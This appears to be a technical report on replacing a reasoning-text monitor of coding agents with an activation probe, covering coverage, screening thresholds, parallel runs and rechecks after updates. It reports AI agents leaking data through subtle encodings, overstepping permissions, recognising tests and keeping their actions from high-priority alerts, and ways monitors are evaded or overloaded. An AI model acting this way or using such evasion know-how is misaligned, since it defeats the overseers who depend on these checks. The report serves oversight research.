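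A probe might overlap with an action-only monitor as little as the rules did or as much as a second judge would. The closest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared classifiers on recorded attempts to get help with weapons. The scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, even though all had learned from much the same examples. Averaging the probe's scores with a language model's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two language models' scores. Neither this test nor their red-team evaluations covered misconduct by agents.

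### Improvements that add no coverage

Yang also tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services. It reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but didn't help them correct any more of the judges' misses. When Yang added the rules to each of the four possible groups of three judges, they corrected the same 86 misses in total with or without the pack. Nearly all the dangerous actions that the pack newly caught came from one collection, where all four judges had already caught them.

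A fourth judge corrected only 22 misses by the same count. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, corrected 9. The rule pack is one example, so it doesn't show how often an improvement is wasted, but it does show that a monitor's own detection rate can be a poor guide to what it adds.

The same thing could happen after a developer switches to a probe. Suppose retraining raises the probe's detection rate from 80% to 84%, so it catches 16 more cases. If the action-only monitor already catches those 16, the number of escapes stays at 60. If all 16 were among the escapes, the number falls to 44. The team improving the probe should therefore focus on the misses that also get past the other safeguards.

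### Scoring "send to human review"

Some monitors can ask for human review instead of blocking or allowing an action. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other safeguards did it for between 2 and 17. Yang scored everything twice, once counting these requests as catches and once as misses, and lists five conclusions that reversed:

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
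|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the lowest of any judge | At least 0.33, similar to the others |
| Comparisons where the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Layers for GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge, against two Claude judges | 1.40 to 1.57, against 1.21 to 1.32 | 1.34 to 1.44, against 1.22 to 1.32 |

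The last three conclusions became stronger or weaker but kept their direction, so "reversed" is too strong a word for them. The first is serious enough on its own, because the most accurate judge under one scoring rule is an ordinary one under the other.

Neither rule is right in general, because the value of requesting a review depends on how good the reviewer is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review commands. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask users to approve each risky command, and auto mode gives that job to a classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (14%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands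 that testers rejected and missed the other 6, so its retained coverage was 96%.

If GPT-5.5 had sent its 47 requests to reviewers like these, the reviewers would have stopped about 6, and its effective miss rate would have been about 8.7%, close to the stricter figure. Trained staff who investigate alarms should do much better than testers clicking through prompts during other work, but their attention may fade too. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

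A developer can measure how often reviewers stop misbehaviour by putting known cases into the review queue. If reviewers stop 80% of them, each case of misbehaviour that the monitor sends for review should count as 0.8 of a catch. This figure may change after the swap, because a probe gives reviewers no passage to check and may send them more cases.

### Full replacement, keeping both, or screening first

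A developer can use both monitors, either by running each on every transcript or by having the probe screen all the transcripts and send the suspicious ones to the reasoning monitor. Suppose each monitor raises 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless transcripts, and both flag the same 200. For screening, the developer gives the probe a second, lower threshold, so that it passes on 10,000 of the harmless transcripts along with more of the misbehaviour. At this threshold, the probe still misses 16 of the 48 cases that the reasoning monitor catches and the probe misses at its original threshold. The action-only monitor catches 4 of those 16.

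There are two ways to treat the transcripts that the probe passes on. The reasoning monitor can decide every case, or the probe can raise an alarm itself when the score is above its original threshold and leave only the uncertain cases to the reasoning monitor. The action-only monitor runs throughout, and the table leaves out its false alarms:

| Arrangement | Cases that escape | Detection rate | False alarms per 100,000 | Transcripts the reasoning monitor reads |
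|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor only (before the swap) | 40 | 90% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Full replacement by the probe | 60 | 85% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both monitors read everything | 24 | 94% | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| Probe screens, reasoning monitor decides | 52 | 87% | 600 | 10,000 |
| Probe screens and can raise alarms itself | 36 | 91% | 1,400 | 9,000 |

Keeping both monitors catches the most, but reviewing the 800 extra false alarms would take about 133 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers can't handle that many, the developer has to raise the thresholds and measure detection again. If the developer combines the two scores into one, as Cunningham et al. and Gao did, a single threshold can control the total number of alarms.

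When the probe both screens and raises alarms, the system detects better than the old one with 9% of the reading, but it raises 400 more false alarms. False alarms are fewest when the reasoning monitor decides, but it dismisses the 48 cases that only the probe recognised, and 16 of those go undetected.

Requiring both monitors to flag a transcript at their original thresholds would reduce false alarms further. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if two stages make independent errors, their detection rates multiply, as do their false-alarm rates. In this example, independent errors would give 64% detection and 10 false alarms per 100,000. But the two monitors share some mistakes, so they both flag 68% of the misbehaviour and 200 harmless transcripts. Two differently worded prompts to the same model would share many more mistakes, and *Agentic Security* calls such a pair "one detector with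 extra latency".

### What a first filter misses

If the reasoning monitor reads only what the probe passes on, then

final detection rate = share of misbehaviour passed on × share of that which the reader catches

The second factor can't exceed 1. If the probe forwards 85% of misbehaviour to the reader, the pair can detect at most 85%, even if the reader is perfect. A better reader can reduce false alarms and its own misses, but it can't catch the other 15%. Only a safeguard that doesn't depend on the probe, such as the action-only monitor, could catch those cases.

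Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for each stage of such a system. A language model first gives a quick yes or no on each risky action. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again and writes out its reasoning.

| Test set | After the quick filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
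| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed some real misbehaviour and could not catch anything the filter had missed. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Anthropic describes this kind of check as complementary to reasoning monitoring, which is a reason to examine carefully what would go undetected if the reasoning monitor were removed.

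A filter can have a low overall error rate and still miss many attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe with two thresholds to detect requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The probe decided the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. One setting cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything and still had a lower error. But the error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the probe's error was 2.6% and the language model's was 2.0%, but when another model had disguised the prompts, the probe missed 42% of attacks and the language model missed 21%. A developer choosing a screening threshold should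 look at the share of misbehaviour that falls below it, not at a combined error.

A rule for choosing which cases to pass on can also depend on an unrealistic test set. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* sent a language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. One fine-tuned model did as well with 40% of the conversations as with all of them. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell among the uncertain ones. In live traffic, where misbehaviour is rare, the median transcript would be plainly harmless, and the rule would send the language model the wrong cases. Choosing cases by fixed score thresholds avoids this problem.

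A trained filter is at particular risk of missing kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied filters that screen requests to websites and pass suspicious ones to a slower system. They trained a small language model without any examples of path traversal, an attack that reaches files outside the permitted folders. When the model could pass on at most 5% of harmless requests, it passed on only 50% to 81% of these attacks across ten training runs. When its training included path traversal, it passed on nearly all of them. Two commercial models that worked from written questions passed on at least 97.6% of every kind of attack, though they may have encountered these public attacks in training. The developer of a screening probe should repeat the tests on held-out behaviour at the screening threshold, because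 results at the alarm threshold don't show how much of that behaviour the probe would close unread.

The study also found a way to overload the slower system. When the researchers padded harmless requests with meaningless data, one of the commercial models forwarded 97% of them. An AI developer whose reasoning monitor normally reads 10% of transcripts needs a plan for when the probe forwards nearly all of them.

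Lowering the probe's screening threshold reduces the risk that a transcript containing misbehaviour is closed without the reasoning monitor reading it. The probe itself takes almost no compute, so doubling the share of transcripts it passes on roughly doubles the total compute. In the example, passing on 20% instead of 10% would still take a fifth of the compute needed for the reasoning monitor to read everything.

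The arrangements also differ in how many cases escape as the reasoning text becomes less informative. Suppose the reasoning monitor eventually caught nothing. If it decided every case, only the action-only monitor's 280 catches would remain, and 120 cases would escape. If the probe could still raise alarms itself, 60 would escape, the same number as after a full replacement.

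## Running both monitors, switching over and rechecking

Tests on collected cases can't show how a probe will perform on live traffic. It might skip transcripts when traffic is heavy, or raise three times the expected number of alarms on a kind of task missing from the test set. Before relying on the probe, the developer should do a parallel run, in which both monitors check the same live traffic but the developer still acts on the old one's verdicts.

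### The parallel run

The run has five steps:

1. Freeze both monitors. For the probe, this means the layer, pooling method, weights and threshold. For the reasoning monitor, it means the instructions, threshold and exact version of the language model.
2. Write down the acceptance criteria and the conditions for going back, and give a dated copy to somebody outside the team.
3. Record the probe's verdicts without acting on them.
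4. Review every transcript on which the monitors disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. Don't tell reviewers which monitor raised the alarm.
5. Compare the results with the criteria. If the team has changed either monitor along the way, start again.

At 10,000 transcripts a day, ten days of traffic would supply the 100,000 transcripts in the running example. With 1,000 false alarms from each monitor, 200 of them shared, the reviewers' work would look like this:

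| Verdicts | Transcripts | Real misbehaviour | Number reviewed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reasoning monitor flags | 820 | 20 | 820 | 137 |
| Only the probe flags | 815 | 15 | 815 | 136 |
| Both flag | 260 | 60 | 260 | 43 |
| Neither flags | 98,105 | 25 | 600 | 100 |

Reviewers would spend 180 of these 416 hours on the old monitor's alarms anyway. The 600 unflagged transcripts are too few to measure how much misbehaviour both monitors miss, because even if reviewers found none in them, there could still be about 490 missed cases. Reviewing them can reveal a large blind spot, or a software fault that left some transcripts without a score.

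### How long the run must last

As before, ruling out a 5% loss takes at least 59 of the old monitor's catches, and a 1% loss at least 299. The average time to collect them is

days = catches needed / (transcripts per day × misbehaviour rate × old monitor's detection rate)

In the running example, the old monitor catches about 8 cases a day (10,000 × 0.0012 × 0.67), and most of them will be mild.

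OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives a rate for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last turn of each with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the redone turns (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in synthetic tests.

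The table gives the average waiting times at 10,000 transcripts a day. The last row uses an invented rate for something very rare that the old monitor always catches.

| Misbehaviour | Old catches per 100,000 transcripts | Time to get 59 | Time to get 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, running example | 80 | 7 days | 37 days |
| Severity 3 or above, at OpenAI's rate | 63 | 9 days | 48 days |
| One case per million transcripts | 0.1 | 16 years | 82 years |

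These times are optimistic. A run long enough to produce 59 catches on average will fall short about half the time, so a developer who wants a 95% chance of getting 59 should plan for an average of about 73. OpenAI counted flags, some of which may be false alarms. Several alarms from one incident count as one case, and each category of misbehaviour needs its own total. A company with 1,000 transcripts a day would wait ten times as long. The wait also grows as agents improve. On the same tasks, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 flags at severity 3, so the test would take about twice as long with Astra as with Sol.

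The developer can therefore use live traffic to measure the false-alarm rate and to check reasonably well how the new monitor handles common misbehaviour. To test it on severe misbehaviour, the developer has to plant cases, and the result will depend on how well it prepares them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, describes an AISI study in which a retired monitor missed at most 0.5% of sabotage attempts prepared with standard prompts, but up to 23% after the researchers improved the attacks.

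### Switching and going back

If the probe meets the criteria, it takes control, first on perhaps 5% of traffic and then on all of it, while the reasoning monitor moves to the background. If the reasoning monitor flags something the probe passed, a reviewer should still look at it, because the agent may be doing harm at that moment.

The developer should have decided in advance what would put the old monitor back in charge. For the coding agent, any one of these might be enough:

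- A reviewer confirms a high-severity case that the reasoning monitor caught and the probe missed.
- The probe raises fewer than 70 alarms in a day, or more than 200.
- The probe catches 11 or fewer of the 20 known-bad cases that the team inserts each week.

With 10,000 transcripts a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe should raise about 100 alarms daily. If alarms are independent, chance alone would produce fewer than 70 on about one day in 1,000. Real alarms come in clusters and are less frequent at weekends, so the developer should use the parallel run to adjust limits like this one. A sudden drop in alarms may mean that there is less to flag or that the probe is broken.

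Known-bad cases test detection directly. Suppose the team runs 20 of them through the probe each week, and the rule is to give a warning if the probe catches 11 or fewer. If the probe normally catches 80%, the rule would give a false warning in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once every two years. If detection fell to 50%, the rule would give a warning within one week 75% of the time and within two weeks 94% of the time. A fall to 70% would take about nine weeks to detect on average, so the team should also add up the results over several months.

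The current version of the agent should carry out these cases in an isolated environment. The team should replace the cases regularly, keep them out of the probe's training data, and test the whole route from alarm to response. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor specific to the test environment and given the full transcript missed almost nothing. But Astra had some success in keeping the production system from giving Astra's actions the top priority, the level that pages the security team. A developer who counted only flags could record such a case as caught even though nobody would have responded in time.

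The developer also has to be able to switch back to the old monitor. If another company hosts the reasoning monitor's language model, that company may retire the model, so the developer needs a tested substitute. The team should practise switching back at least once before it turns off the background run.

### What an update does to a probe

A model update can shift the activations that a probe's weights were fitted to without causing any visible fault. To measure how often this matters, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update. Four monitoring tasks, six layers and five training samples for each probe gave 2,520 usable comparisons.

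Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54%. AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven of the fine-tuned comparisons and in none of the 840 quantized ones.

AUROC again gave a poor idea of the loss at a usable threshold. These are the results for each monitoring task, over all the updates:

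| What the probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate | Comparisons where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Requests the model should refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probe had the second-smallest fall in AUROC but the largest fall in detection. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even though some of the updates trained the model on refusals, so a developer can't assume from the topic of the new training alone that a probe will still work or that it will fail.

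In most cases the information was still in the activations but had moved. In a sample of 42 comparisons, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same ordinary texts through the old and new versions and fits a matrix A that converts the new activations, a′, into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then works on the converted activations:

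score = w · (Aa′) + b

In a separate test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. However, the standard was low, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. The probes also classified prompts to small models rather than misconduct by agents. A developer should therefore try the repair first but still measure detection afterwards.

Duan concludes that any fine-tuning should trigger a new test by default. Other changes call for one too, since every stage of building a model can affect how it reasons, as Wang, Low and colleagues found. A schedule for the coding agent might be:

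| What has changed | Smallest reasonable recheck |
|---|---|
| Quantization or another change meant to leave outputs alone | False-alarm rate and the known-bad cases |
| Fine-tuning | New threshold, then detection in every category |
| New base model, architecture or reinforcement learning | The full set of tests, including unfamiliar behaviour and deliberate evasion |
| New tools, languages or much longer tasks | Harmless and bad cases from the new setting |
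| An incident that the probe missed | Variants of the incident, and a search of past transcripts for similar ones |
| The reasoning monitor or action-only monitor | Misses that get past every safeguard |
| Nothing known for three months | False-alarm rate and detection on recent traffic |

Yearly reassessment, as in the card-payment rules, would be far too infrequent for an agent.

### When the new model writes little reasoning

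The hardest model update to handle is one that leaves the reasoning monitor with almost no reasoning to read. Running both monitors on the new model would then compare the probe with a monitor that no longer works, so the probe could match it while catching very little.

The number of flags also becomes hard to interpret. Astra had 53% fewer flags at severity 3 than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI gives this as evidence that Astra behaves better. But OpenAI's monitor uses the reasoning text, and Astra's is less informative. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, so that its 73 flags represented about 91 cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often, its 34 flags would mean the monitor caught only 37% of cases. A fall that large seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that actions alone usually reveal highly destructive behaviour, but a smaller fall could still explain part of the drop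 in flags.

A bridging design avoids the direct comparison. It uses the last model with readable reasoning, here called the old agent, to connect the reasoning monitor to the probe, and planted cases to connect the probe to the new agent:

1. Run both monitors on the old agent's real and planted cases, and measure the probe's detection rate and retained coverage.
2. Carry the probe over to the new agent, by realigning the activations or by retraining, and set its threshold on the new agent's harmless work.
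3. Give the new agent the same planted tasks. Use only tasks where the software can establish what happened without the reasoning text, for example by recording whether the agent opened a forbidden file.
4. Estimate how well the probe would do on the new agent's real misbehaviour.

The estimate is

detection on new real cases ≈ detection on new planted cases × (detection on old real cases / detection on old planted cases)

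Suppose the probe caught 90% of the old agent's planted cases and 80% of its real ones, and it catches 81% of the new agent's planted cases. The estimate for the new agent's real cases is 81% × 80/90 = 72%.

The calculation assumes that planted cases exaggerate the probe's performance by the same factor for both agents. That assumption could fail if the new agent misbehaves in ways the old one never did, works out silently what the old one wrote down (leaving the probe no reasoning tokens to use), or recognises planted cases more often. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

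The developer can test the bridge on two older agents that both wrote readable reasoning. The team treats the later agent's reasoning as unreadable, makes the estimate, and then checks it against cases that the reasoning monitor and human reviewers found. If the estimate is 72% and the measured rate is 50%, the method isn't ready for an agent on which nobody can check the estimate. A close match is weaker evidence for the method than a mismatch is against it, because the loss of readable reasoning may be what breaks the assumption.

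Carrying the probe over is a separate difficulty, since a new model may have a different number of layers and activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. For activation vectors u and v, the measure is the angle between them:

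distance = arccos(u · v / (|u||v|))

Every model processes the same anchors, so a probe trained on these distances in one model can work in another without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. An AUROC of 0.90 is 0.40 above chance, so keeping 85% of that margin would give 0.84.

Some transfers did much worse than the average. On one set of trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73, keeping only 58% of its margin above chance. Bakker and Louizos found that a transferred probe could fail even when a probe trained on the new model would have worked well. The models were also small, and none of the tasks involved an agent's misconduct. The method is a sensible way to get a first probe running on the day of an update, but whether to keep that probe still has to depend on how it performs on the planted cases.

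With some new models, developers will be able to run both monitors on some of the transcripts. OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable mostly because its reasoning was shorter or empty. When Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote at length, the gap between them largely closed on three test tasks but remained on two others, including one about destructive actions. A developer could run both monitors on the new agent's longer transcripts, but the results would be evidence about those transcripts only, because the agent probably writes more on tasks it can't do without writing out its reasoning.

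Another option is to train a copy of the new agent to write informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar's method might suit this because it uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the copy doesn't learn to satisfy the reasoning monitor. But the extra training would change the copy's activations and perhaps its behaviour, so tests on the copy could add to tests on the agent itself but not replace them.

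In this situation, turning the reasoning monitor back on won't help if the probe fails. When the condition for going back is met, the developer therefore has to return to the old agent, or remove the new agent's most dangerous permissions until a monitor works.

### Keeping the reasoning logs

Taylor's study of oversight treats investigating incidents as a separate task from monitoring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines oversight to include understanding, after an incident, what happened. A developer who stops using reasoning text to raise alarms should therefore keep storing it for investigations.

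Transcript text is cheap to store. With 10,000 transcripts a day, 50,000 tokens per transcript and about four bytes per token, the text takes 2 gigabytes a day. Saving a single layer of activations for the same transcripts, with 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, would take about 4 terabytes a day. It makes more sense to keep the text and recompute the activations with the saved versions of the agent when an investigation needs them.

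The agent must not be able to edit or delete the logs, and only investigators should have access to them, since they will contain users' private data. The developer should keep the logs out of training that rewards the agent for reasoning that looks innocent. Running the old reasoning monitor on a random 1% of the stored transcripts would take little compute and might reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the probe has never caught.

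### What developers disclose

In OpenAI's monitorability results, monitors with the full context and monitors with only the reasoning both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, partly because it hid its actions less well. In one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra put them in conspicuous code comments, while Sol used subtler methods, such as the first letters of lines. Astra was also much better at following instructions about its reasoning text. When that text was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

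The system card is less clear about what will replace the current monitor. OpenAI says its production monitor for Astra reads the full transcript, and lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. In a separate document, it describes its internal system as starting with activation probes. Both descriptions can be true if the probes only choose what the other monitor reads, but the documents don't make clear what role the probes have with Astra. OpenAI also promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't tell when a model has passed it.

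Davies and Bearman propose that every leading developer report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the model's basic architecture
- how readable the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how faithful it is
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system
- how much the reasoning adds to monitoring actions alone

They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported some of these five items but none had reported them all, although every item had appeared in at least one company's disclosures. They also want developers to state any important difference between the monitor they tested and the one they use. draganover suggests also disclosing how a model's perplexity relates to the length of task it can do without written reasoning. Developers could use this to anticipate that the next model may need a bridge.

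This list was designed for reasoning monitors. A developer could report all five items without mentioning that a probe had taken over, because a figure for the whole monitoring system doesn't show which monitor produced it. A disclosure about a replacement should also give the date of the change, the new monitor's role, the retained coverage in each category, the number of cases that get past every safeguard, and the conditions for switching back to the old monitor.

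### What an outside reviewer needs

Outside review of such claims has a precedent. After OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning text while training several models, it investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. To reach a similar judgement about a replacement monitor, a reviewer would need:

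- the dated acceptance criteria and the frozen version of each monitor
- every monitor's verdict on every test case, with its source, category, severity and the incident it belongs to
- a sample of raw transcripts that the reviewer chooses, including some that neither monitor flagged
- a way to run both monitors on the reviewer's own cases
- a record of whether either monitor influenced the agent's training
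- the share of live traffic that each monitor covers
- the results of every recheck since the switch, including failures

The reviewer's own cases matter most, because the developer can't have tuned the probe to them. If the probe catches all of 59 independent reviewer-written cases that the reasoning monitor caught, the reviewer can rule out a loss of 5% or more on cases of that kind. Guan and colleagues' public test data could supply some tasks, though a developer may already have used them to build a probe.

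A bridging study requires equal access to both agents, and outsiders don't always get it. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5. With that access, a reviewer could not have repeated the comparison between the old and new monitors on GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer access is possible. Davies and Bearman point to a pilot assessment in which several developers gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, their internal models along with the raw reasoning.
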